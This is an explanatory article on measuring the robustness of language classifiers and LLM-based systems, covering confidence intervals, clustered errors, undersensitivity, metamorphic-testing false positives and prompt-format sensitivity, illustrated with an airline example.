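For 3 failures in 200 tests, the normal-approximation formula gives a 95% interval of −0.2% to 3.2%, but a failure rate can't be negative. For no failures it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 200 passes prove the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

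The exact interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids both problems. It covers every true rate under which three failures would be unsurprising:

- If the true rate were 0.3%, only 2.5% of samples would have three failures or more.
- If the true rate were 4.3%, only 2.5% of samples would have three failures or fewer.

The interval therefore runs from 0.3% to 4.3%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually a little narrower and here gives 0.5% to 4.3%. Common statistics packages compute both.

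The DistilBERT study used about 200 reviews, which is enough to support the claim that the model handles negation much worse than typos, unless the negation rule left most of the reviews unaltered. It is too few to rank typos against word order. Karanam and Bhargav describe the model as robust to reordering and sensitive to typos, but in their results it failed more often on word order (seven failures) than on typos (three).

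Both rules started from the same reviews, so the comparison should use only the reviews that failed under one rule and passed under the other. If no review failed under both, the split is seven to three, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven in about a third of runs of ten tosses. If all three typo failures also failed on word order, the split is four to none, and a fair coin would produce a split that uneven in one in eight runs of four tosses. Neither split is convincing evidence of a real difference between the rules.

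The interval covers only sampling error, not the difference between the mix of clear and ambiguous reviews that Karanam and Bhargav selected and what the airline's customers write. A different task can also reverse the profile. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), synonyms damaged a language model's grading of students' answers more than typos did. Some synonyms changed the meaning of the answer or broke its grammar, so part of that damage came from the perturbation rule.

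### Many cases from one text or template

These intervals assume that the cases are independent, but cases in a suite often aren't, because testers make many of them from the same text. Suppose the airline now collects 500 messages that all name a city, tries ten other cities in each, and finds that the label changes in 500 of the 5,000 pairs. The textbook formula gives 10%, plus or minus 0.8 points.

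But when the classifier is nearly undecided on a message, its label may flip whichever new city is used. If the ten pairs from each message always passed or failed together, the airline would effectively have 500 observations, and the margin would be 2.6 points, about three times as wide.

Most suites fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

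$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases. To get $D_c$ for a group $c$, the tester scores each case (say 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass), subtracts the whole suite's average from each score, and adds up the differences within the group. If the cases in a group pass or fail together, the differences have the same sign and $D_c$ is far from zero. If their results are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the error is close to the ordinary one.

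Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for models made by Anthropic, where he works. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A tester can't guess the ratio beforehand and has to calculate it.

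Resampling gives a similar correction without the formula:

1. Group the cases by the text they came from.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Keep all the cases in each group drawn, and count a group twice if it comes up twice.
3. Work out the failure rate in this new collection.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

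When a tester generates cases from sentence templates, each template is a group. A suite of 3,000 sentences from five templates therefore has only five groups, which is too few for this method. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave unreliable intervals when data were scarce, and they recommend Bayesian methods in that situation. With five templates, it may be more useful to report each template's failure rate so that readers can see how much the rates differ.

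### Systems that give different answers each time

The DistilBERT classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same text. Many systems built on large language models choose each word partly at random, so some pairs of their outputs will differ even if the tester changes nothing.

To find out how many, the tester sends each original text twice and counts the changed answers. As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose that reruns of unaltered messages change 4% of the answers and that typos change 10%. The excess is about 6 points:

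$$10\% - 4\% = 6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the two rates are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the excess is roughly 3 percentage points either way with 500 messages. With 100 messages it is about 7 points, which is too wide for the airline to tell whether typos had any effect.

The subtraction gives the size of the effect across all the messages, but doesn't identify which messages the typos affected. Take a message that the system calls negative in 70% of runs and neutral in the rest. Two runs on the unaltered text will disagree

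$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$$

of the time, so a flip after a typo is weak evidence about that message. To learn more, the tester has to run both versions many times and compare the shares. If the original comes out negative in ten runs out of ten and the version with the typo in five out of ten, the typo probably matters. Miller also recommends repeated runs, with one average score per question, because several answers to one question are not independent observations.

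When the output is free text, two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tester collects many answers to the original input and the perturbed version, then compares the difference between the two collections with the model's ordinary variation. The method produces an effect size and a p-value without access to the model's internals.

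Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, unless the system will run at that setting in use. At zero, the system always gives its most probable answer. A fall in the probability of "negative" from 51% to 49% therefore reverses the answer, while a fall from 95% to 55% leaves it unchanged.

### When the output should have changed

A system can have a low failure rate on every invariance test because its output depends too little on its input. This fault is called undersensitivity, the opposite of oversensitivity, and it occurs when the output stays the same although the meaning has changed. The DistilBERT model's failure on negation is an example.

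*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) drew an early contrast between image classifiers, which attackers fool with tiny changes that don't affect what the picture shows, and the reading systems it tested, which made mistakes because they missed small edits that completely changed a sentence's meaning.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to items from ten existing test sets, usually changing the correct answer. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for instance, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of two events. An original and its rewrites form a contrast set, and a system is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right.

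A BERT model classified 93.8% of the original film reviews correctly and 84.2% of the rewrites. Its consistency score, the share of reviews for which it classified both versions correctly, was 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the rewrites, so the rewrites were not simply harder. The consistency score also detects a system that gives every review the same answer, because such a system would score zero on pairs with opposite labels.

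Experts needed one to three minutes to write most of the examples. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues automated the search in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020). They took questions that a BERT model had answered from a passage and replaced the names in them. For example, they changed "the United States" to "Tuvalu" in a question about when the country withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. The passage didn't contain an answer to the new question, and the model had been trained to label such questions unanswerable. The researchers counted a failure if they found an altered question for which the model gave its old answer with more confidence than before.

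The researchers found a successful alteration for 44.0% of questions when they allowed 32 candidate names at each step, and for 54.7% when they allowed 256, so the rate depends on how many candidates the tester tries. When they read 100 of these altered questions, 84 were valid, and the others were garbled or still had the original answer.

Later and much larger models have the same fault. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, swapped a pivotal word in each, such as "max" for "min", and ran the models' code on the tests for the original problem. Code that still passed had probably solved the original problem instead of the altered one. Code from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed in 46% of cases, and the models seem to have adapted to the change in the other 54%.

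Even the 54% figure overstates how often the models adapted. They also failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit, so some of the apparent adaptation was ordinary failure. An unperturbed baseline is needed here too, but in this case the background errors make the system look better. Code that fails the old tests also doesn't necessarily solve the new problem.

The models seem to have struggled partly because they recognised the problems. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the descriptive function name with a neutral one, the pass rate fell from 46% to 34%. Versions that reason at length before answering did no better on the swapped words. Newer models may do better, but a test like this is easy to repeat on them.

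*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that models were undersensitive to negation after their weights had been edited to insert a new fact. Models edited to give English as the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux also confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

### Fixing one fault can worsen the other

A developer who sees many invariance failures may retrain the model on perturbed texts with unchanged labels. This training teaches the model to ignore small edits, including some that should change its output.

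Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured both effects on natural language inference. Before and after training BERT and RoBERTa with random synonym swaps, they searched for synonyms that wrongly changed the answer and antonyms that wrongly left it the same. For BERT, the share of texts with a synonym failure fell from 36% to 11%, while the share with an antonym failure rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, synonym failures fell from 31% to 10% and antonym failures rose from 56% to 67%. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data fell by less than two points in both models, so it gave little sign of the increase in antonym failures.

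Their explanation is that similar wording doesn't reliably indicate similar meaning. Replacing five words with synonyms may make a sentence look very different without changing what it means, while replacing one word with an antonym can reverse the meaning and leave the sentence looking almost identical. A model that learns to give the same answer to all similarly worded sentences will get the antonym case wrong.

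Reducing undersensitivity can also make a model less accurate on some questions. Welbl and colleagues retrained their model on altered questions, with "no answer" as the correct response, and its failure rate under the larger search fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. Its exact-match score rose from 76.0% to 80.7% on unanswerable questions but fell from 70.1% to 66.1% on answerable ones. The overall score barely changed, from 73.0% to 73.4%.

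Training on both synonym and antonym substitutions can reduce both kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues trained models to keep their internal representation of a text close to those of its synonym variants and far from those of its antonym variants. With the better of two designs, BERT's antonym failures fell from 57% to 34% and its synonym failures from 37% to 26%. Training on synonyms alone had cut synonym failures further, to 11%.

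## Whether a failed test shows a real fault

A failure rate counts every broken relation, including those that break because the test is wrong. Suppose a script misspells one word in each question and turns "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The system answers "Santiago" to the original question and "unknown" to the misspelled one, so the script reports a failure. But hardly anyone would recognise "apitpul" as a misspelling of "capital", so "unknown" is a reasonable answer.

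I made up the two answers, but the misspelled question comes from LLMORPH, the tool Cho and colleagues used to run their half-million tests. When they read a sample of the reported failures, they judged about 62% to be real faults and the rest to be false positives.

### Bad perturbations and bad comparisons

False positives most often came from faulty perturbations. Some, such as "apitpul", changed the correct answer in an invariance test. Others altered the input too little to justify the change in output that the relation required.

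Whether a perturbation preserves the label depends on the task. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings does not change the answer, while replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise a sentiment score. A perturbation can also change the meaning of a text without changing its label. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, give the example of two positive reviews, one in which the reviewer watched a nice film "at home" and one in which they watched it "at cinema".

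Other false positives came from how LLMORPH compared outputs. For question answering, it instructed the model to write "unknown" if the text gave no answer. When the model worded this response differently for the two versions of the input, the tool sometimes treated the answers as different. This mistake caused 31% of the false positives in question answering.

The tool converts free-text answers to embeddings and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. By default, it treats answers as equivalent if they score above 0.8. Cho and colleagues used preliminary data to choose thresholds that would keep 75% of the real faults, accepting the loss of the other quarter in exchange for fewer false alarms.

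Some tasks also have more than one right answer. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I can correctly say "son" or "successor". If the model gives one answer and then the other, a test that requires the same answer both times will report a failure. Natural language inference has only three possible labels, so a script can compare them exactly, and the sample contained no false positives of this kind for that task.

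An answer of "unknown" can also be part of a real fault. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked what features glaciers form. The model correctly answered "unknown". After the tool added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". (Glaciers do carve cirques, but the sentence doesn't say so, and the instructions told the model to use only the information given.)

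### What the 62% applies to

For the original study, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks. From these they catalogued 191 relations covering 24 tasks. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran them on question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction (naming the relationship between two things in a text). The models were a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now well behind the best systems.

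The mean failure rate across all tests was 18%. It ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2 across models, and from 0% to 80% across relations.

The highest and lowest failure rates partly reflect how strict each relation is. The 80% rate came from swapping two entities with an asymmetrical relationship, such as parent and child, which should reverse the model's answer. One relation with a 0% rate started with a text that implied two statements and required only that the model not call those statements contradictory, so only one of the three possible labels counted as a failure.

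To find out how many failures showed real faults, the researchers randomly sampled three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, 967 in all according to their results. Three of the researchers divided the cases between them, apparently with one reader for each case, so there is no figure for how often two readers would have agreed.

Multiplying the 18% by the 62% suggests that about 11% of the tests found real faults. This estimate is rough because the sample gave every combination the same weight, regardless of how many failures each had produced.

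Suppose the airline runs 2,000 typo pairs and 2,000 synonym pairs, and then checks 60 failures of each type:

| Perturbation | Pairs | Reported failures | Checked | Real among those checked | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 2,000 | 300 | 60 | 48 (80%) | 240 |
| Synonyms | 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 24 (40%) | 40 |

The reported failure rate is 10% (400 of 4,000 tests). In the checked sample, 72 of 120 failures (60%) were real. Typos produced three times as many failures as synonyms, and a larger share of the typo failures were real. Scaling up each type separately therefore gives 280 real failures, or 7% of all tests, compared with the 6% obtained by multiplying the two overall rates.

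A failed LLMORPH test could show a real fault or be a false positive. Cho and colleagues report false-positive rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so the share of failures that are real faults depends on which combinations produced the most failures.

### Running the failures again

A team might try to weed out false positives by repeating each failed test and keeping only the failures that recur. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing groups nine more times with the same inputs. About three in five failed in at least six of the ten runs, including the original, and 28% failed in all ten. Most of the failures were therefore not one-off accidents of random sampling.

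Repeating each test ten times did not separate real faults from false positives. Among the hand-checked failures, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false positives failed all ten times. If a perturbation has changed the right answer, a good model's answer will differ from its original one in every run, so the test will fail every time. Of the false positives caused by bad perturbations, 46% failed in all ten runs.

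False positives caused by the comparison were less persistent, probably because a slight change in wording was enough for the tool to recognise the answers as equivalent. Between 0% and 11% failed every time, depending on the type.

These figures also show that the hand-checked sample was unrepresentative. Between 21% and 23% of the sample failed all ten times, compared with 28% of all the failures.

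The researchers did not rerun the groups that passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another attempt. The experiment therefore shows how stable the failures were, but not how many faults a single run missed.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

Because the inputs came from labelled datasets, Cho and colleagues could also check whether each model's answer to the unaltered text was correct. The table gives the results as percentages of all test groups. The last row has their approximate overall figures, which don't add up to exactly 100.

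| Task | Relation held, answer right | Relation held, answer wrong | Relation broken, answer right | Relation broken, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 59 | 23 | 13 | 6 |
| Question answering | 67 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| Sentiment analysis | 59 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Relation extraction | 9 | 57 | 4 | 30 |
| Overall | 53 | 27 | 11 | 10 |

In about 27% of the groups, the test passed although the original answer was wrong. Among the groups with a wrong original answer, nearly three quarters passed. A model that misreads a text often misreads the altered version in the same way.

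Relation extraction inflates the 27%. Its dataset lists several possible relations for each input, and the researchers kept one at random, so some answers they counted as wrong were probably right. In the other three tasks, the share that passed with a wrong original answer ranged from 13% to 23%, which is still many missed errors.

In another 11% of the groups, the relation broke even though the original answer was right. Cho and colleagues treat these as faults that labelled testing missed, but some are false positives. A team that has labels can often find the real faults without a metamorphic relation, by scoring the answer to a label-preserving variant against the original label.

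A small calculation shows how little consistency reveals about accuracy. Suppose every question has exactly one right answer, every perturbation preserves it, and the model gives different answers in a share $f$ of the pairs. Each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer out of two, so

$$\text{error rate over all answers} \ge \frac{f}{2}.$$

If 11% of the pairs fail, at least 5.5% of the answers are wrong. The failure rate sets no upper limit on the error rate, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions of every question fails no pairs.

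Repeated sampling also misses errors that the model makes every time, because comparing matching answers cannot reveal that they are wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and defines them as wrong answers that the model repeats, in substance, in all of a set of random samples (15 in its experiments).

Accuracy scores can miss inconsistency, so a buyer needs to measure both accuracy and consistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between phrasings, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Models often answered at least one version of a question correctly, which suggests that they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it reliably.

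### Filters for bad perturbations

Reading failures by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to remove invalid ones automatically. The share that is invalid depends on the type of perturbation. *perturber* (2026) used a language model to check whether altered questions kept their meaning. The model accepted all the formatting changes but only 74% of the word-level changes. It also accepted 15% of a control set whose content had been deliberately changed, so it made some mistakes.

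False alarms were a problem before large language models. Huang and colleagues ran four testing methods, including CheckList's perturbations, on five BERT-based classifiers, and the methods reported 3,262 errors in 8,000 cases. The researchers then showed people 500 of the reported errors, 100 from each dataset, and 44% were false alarms because the correct label had changed.

Many testing methods already compared the changed sentence with the original for similarity, but whole-sentence similarity is a poor guide when only one word has changed, because all the other words match. Comparing single words can also fail. BERT's embeddings of "accept" and "reject" have a cosine similarity of 0.846, although swapping one for the other can reverse a review. AEON, the filter that Huang and colleagues built, gives extra weight to a window of about five tokens (words or parts of words) around each change.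 Of the failures that AEON kept, 26.2% were false alarms, compared with 44% before filtering.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier gives a different answer. One of these, TextFooler, had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers tightened the attack's similarity thresholds until human judges generally agreed that the replacements preserved the meaning, and they added a grammar check. With these changes, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

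A stricter filter also removes some valid attacks, so that drop does not mean every discarded attack was invalid. The failure rate after filtering depends on both how many invalid attacks the filter keeps and how many valid ones it removes.

### Explanation-guided testing

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, built a larger experiment around a filter of this kind. They tested four small models given extra training for a single task, which companies often run in-house because they are cheap and fast. The four were DistilBERT, BART-large, and two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one that outputs class scores and one that writes the label as text. The models classified film reviews (SST-2), news stories (AG News) and reports users had filed on GitHub, a site for software projects.

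The method has three steps:

1. An attribution method scores how much each word contributed to the model's answer. The one that worked best, called occlusion, masks each word in turn and measures how much the answer's score falls.
2. A larger language model removes or weakens the most influential word, or inserts a misleading one. For comparison, the researchers also used simple rules, such as deleting the word outright.
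3. Two filters discard variants that seem to have changed the meaning or that read badly.

The meaning filter uses a separate natural language inference model. It requires some probability that the original $x$ entails the variant $x'$, and that the variant entails the original:

$$\min\big(P(x \text{ entails } x'),\; P(x' \text{ entails } x)\big) > 0.08.$$

The fluency filter uses GPT-2 to compute perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's words are, and rejects a variant if its perplexity is more than about 35% higher than the original's.

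The filters made a large difference in some settings. For DistilBERT, with occlusion choosing the words, these percentages of variants changed the prediction:

| Dataset | Direct deletion, before filtering | After | Rewriting by a language model, before filtering | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 17.57 | 1.71 | 7.10 | 2.54 |
| AG News | 2.37 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| GitHub reports | 4.03 | 2.42 | 11.08 | 8.48 |

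On SST-2, deletion looked more than twice as effective as rewriting before filtering, but less effective than rewriting afterwards. The most influential word in a short film review is often the one that gives the verdict, so if a test deletes "boring" from "a boring film", a changed prediction may be correct. In GitHub reports, more of the surrounding text supports the correct label, so fewer deletions would change that label.

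Across all models and datasets, the language-model methods produced about 2.3 times as many verified failures as the simple rules. Most of this gain seems to have come from rewriting. Replacing direct deletion with rewriting raised the average rate after filtering from 1.48% to 4.27%, while choosing the word by occlusion instead of at random raised it from 3.91% to 4.63%.

### How far to trust the filter

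An entailment threshold of 0.08 is very low, since a variant can pass even when the inference model gives a 90% probability that one text does not follow from the other. Morris and colleagues had relied on human judgments, but Chen and Besenk chose the threshold by finding a bend in the curve that shows how many failures survive as the filter becomes stricter. The bend marks a convenient trade-off, but it doesn't show that the surviving failures are valid.

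A higher threshold would not remove every bad case. The paper's examples include changing "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." The filter gives this pair an entailment score of 0.65, so it would pass even with a threshold of 0.5. But a sentiment classifier that changed from positive to negative when "terrible" was added would arguably be correct.

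Chen and Besenk also had people judge whether the variants in a sample of 383 pairs kept the original label and read naturally. The annotators agreed moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They judged that 179 (94.7%) of the 189 variants that the meaning filter accepted kept the original label. They judged the same of 66 of the 108 variants that it rejected, so the filter discarded many valid tests.

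The 94.7% may also be too high for failures. The researchers seem to have included variants that left the prediction unchanged in their sample. Variants that change the prediction are more likely to be invalid, because a good model changes its answer when the correct answer changes. In the human sample, the meaning filter accepted about 73% of the valid variants and 19% of the invalid ones. If half of a set of failures come from invalid variants and the filter performs just as well on them, about one in five of the failures it accepts will still come from invalid variants.

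The fluency filter can also exclude realistic test cases. People judged about 74% of the direct deletions to preserve the label but only 43.5% to be fluent. An airline whose customers write "flight late again no email" has good reason to care how its classifier handles text that isn't fluent.

For these reasons, the true failure rate for deletion on SST-2 is below 17.57%, but it is not 1.71% and may well be higher. Chen and Besenk describe the failures that remain after filtering as candidates, not confirmed errors.

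Some individual failures are still informative. On GitHub reports, removing "bug" or "question" made models such as BART-large choose the wrong category, even when the remaining text showed an error message or asked for help. On AG News, removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European shares changed the prediction. The agency's name is irrelevant to whether a story is about business or sport, so this is good evidence of a shortcut.

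Chen and Besenk analysed 2,320 surviving failures and found that nearly half of the words responsible were nouns or names. This share is hard to interpret because headlines and bug reports contain a lot of nouns. Showing that models depend unusually heavily on nouns would require comparing the share with how often nouns appear in the texts and how often the method selected them.

### Checking a sample before reporting a rate

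A team that wants to publish a failure rate doesn't have to read every failure, but it does need a random sample and a record of how it drew the sample. The studies above suggest a procedure:

1. Write down what the correct answer depends on in this task, so that annotators can tell when a perturbation has changed it.
2. Within each type of perturbation, draw failures at random. Draw some passing pairs too.
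3. Have at least two people do the task on both versions of each text without seeing the system's answers.
4. Where the correct answer is the same for both versions, show the annotators the two outputs and ask whether they amount to the same answer.
5. Label each reported failure as real, as an invalid perturbation or as a mistaken comparison. Scale up the results separately for each type of perturbation.

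Morris and colleagues warn against asking people whether two texts are "similar", because they may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. It is better to ask whether the change preserved the meaning, or to have people label both versions.

*EST-PRM* (2026), a study of models that grade reasoning steps, provides a good example of such an audit. Three annotators independently checked 500 altered chains of reasoning without knowing the type of alteration or the model's score. Their agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then removed invalid cases from the main analysis, leaving 4,687 of the original 5,000.

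The passing pairs matter because the failure rate is a share of *valid* cases. In the airline's typo test, 300 of 2,000 pairs failed, which is 15%, and the audit put the number of real failures at about 240. Suppose that 9 of the 60 failures it checked had unreadable typos and 3 had comparison errors. Suppose also that 10 of 100 passing pairs it checked had unreadable typos. Scaled up, that makes 45 invalid failures and 170 invalid passes, which leaves 1,785 valid pairs. The corrected failure rate is

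$$\frac{240}{2{,}000 - 45 - 170} \approx 13.4\%.$$

If the team had removed the false positives but left the invalid passes in the denominator, it would have reported a rate of 12%, which is too low. Checking passes can also reveal faults that the comparison missed, and pairs in which the system gave the same wrong answer twice.

The audit's estimate is also uncertain. It found 48 real failures out of 60, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 88% for the share of failures that are real. The number of real typo failures could therefore be between about 205 and 265. The team should report this range alongside the raw and corrected rates.

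If there are too many failures for people to read, a language model can judge the rest, but the team has to correct for its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's accuracy on a calibration set that people have also labelled. Suppose the judge accepts a share $a_1$ of the real failures and $a_0$ of the false ones. If it accepts a share $A$ of all the failures, the share that are real is

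$$\theta = \frac{A - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

With $a_1 = 90\%$, $a_0 = 20\%$ and $A = 62\%$, the formula gives 60%. If the judge accepts false failures at nearly the same rate as real ones, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate becomes unstable. The interval should account for sampling error in both the calibration set and the test set.

A calibration set built from one system's failures may not suit another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same calibration for several models can make their comparison unreliable. An airline choosing between two vendors should therefore have people label failures from both systems, especially if the vendors' corrected rates are close.

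## Testing systems built on large language models

Suppose the airline replaces its sentiment classifier with a chat assistant built on a general-purpose language model. The airline writes a prompt rather than training the model. The prompt is a page or so of instructions about tone, refund policy and the format of the answers. When a customer sends a message, the airline's software adds it to the prompt, often along with pages from the help site and results from tools such as the booking system. The model receives all of this as one text, and a tester can perturb any part of it.

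| Part of the input | Who controls it | Example of a perturbation | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's prompt | The airline | Replace a colon with a dash | The decision stays the same |
| User's text | The customer | Add a typo | The decision stays the same |
| Retrieved documents | The help site and its search engine | Remove the page with the answer | The assistant says it doesn't know |
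| Tool results | The booking system | Return a timeout error | The assistant tries again or reports the problem |

The airline chooses one prompt and may keep it for months, so sensitivity to the prompt's wording matters mostly when the airline edits the prompt, compares models, or gets a new model version from its vendor, perhaps without notice. Sensitivity to customers' wording matters all the time, because customers phrase things differently every day.

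Changes to the prompt and to the user's text also interact. Many prompts contain worked examples, and Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, perturbed the examples and the user's question separately. With clean examples, synonym swaps in school maths questions lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points. When they perturbed all eight examples in the same way as the question, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on average, excluding typos, where this didn't help. The failure rate on customers' text therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, so the airline should test them together.

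### Scores that depend on the prompt's format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much formatting alone can change a model's score. They kept the instructions and examples the same and varied the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering. "Passage: ... Answer: ..." might become "PASSAGE - ... ANSWER - ...", for instance. They defined the spread over a set of equivalent formats $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ as

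$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D),$$

where $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on the dataset $D$ with format $p_i$.

A single bad format can account for most of a spread. If five formats score 91%, 90%, 89%, 88% and 74%, the spread is 17 points, but without the last format it would be 3. Adding formats can only widen the spread or leave it unchanged, so a spread over 10 formats is not comparable with one over 300.

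Testing every prompt format on every question requires many model calls. FormatSpread uses half of its evaluation budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and it tests the formats with the most extreme scores so far on more questions. It needs only black-box access to the model.

Across 53 tasks, with 10 formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats. The choice of format could also change which model scored higher. In about 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format.

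### How much of the spread comes from the scoring

These models are long out of date, and the scoring method may have exaggerated their sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by checking whether it gave the correct option a higher probability than the other permitted options. A model can fail this check even if it would have written a correct answer in its own words.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates. To compare scoring methods, they scored the replies both with the usual automatic methods and with a judge model, a language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right.

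On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so the figure is probably a typo for 1.7.) A judge wasn't always necessary, since on a set of maths problems, a script that could recognise equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

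This is good evidence that scoring inflated the spread in some well-known tests, but weaker evidence that prompts barely affect individual answers. People also graded the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues read the figures as showing minimal impact, which is fair only for average accuracy, because at least one template changed whether the reply was right for about a quarter of the questions.

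A scoring artefact can also be a real fault in a deployed system. Suppose the airline's software routes messages by checking whether the model's reply is exactly "refund", and the model sometimes writes "The customer wants a refund". A judge would accept both replies, but the software would send the message with the longer reply to the wrong queue. The airline should test with the same parser it uses in operation.

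### Measurements on models from 2025

*Brittlebench* covers GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. Its researchers, most of them at Meta, perturbed multiple-choice questions and asked each model for the letter of the answer. For each group of perturbations, they measured the drop in accuracy caused by the most damaging one. The table gives these drops in per cent for four of the models, averaged over six benchmarks.

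| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models coped much better than the small Llama model with stray characters around the prompt, which an operator can usually prevent, but little or no better with the typos and spacing errors that customers will always make. Each figure is for the worst perturbation in its group, so typical drops are smaller. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions, making them easier.

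*Brittlebench* also reports that perturbations account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. This does not mean that they change half of the answers. The method splits the variance in correctness into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others, $V_{\text{item}}$, and a part that comes from the same question going right in one version and wrong in another, $V_{\text{prompt}}$. The brittleness score is

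$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

A model tested on ten questions, each asked in many versions, might always be right on six, always wrong on two, and right half the time on the other two. Then $V_{\text{prompt}} = 0.05$ and $V_{\text{item}} = 0.16$, so its brittleness is 24%. A better model might always be right on eight and right half the time on two. It is unstable on the same number of questions, but $V_{\text{item}}$ falls to 0.04 and its brittleness rises to 56%. A strong model can therefore get a high brittleness score because there are few questions it always gets wrong. The researchers ran each version once, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ also includes any random variation, and they describe it as an upper bound.

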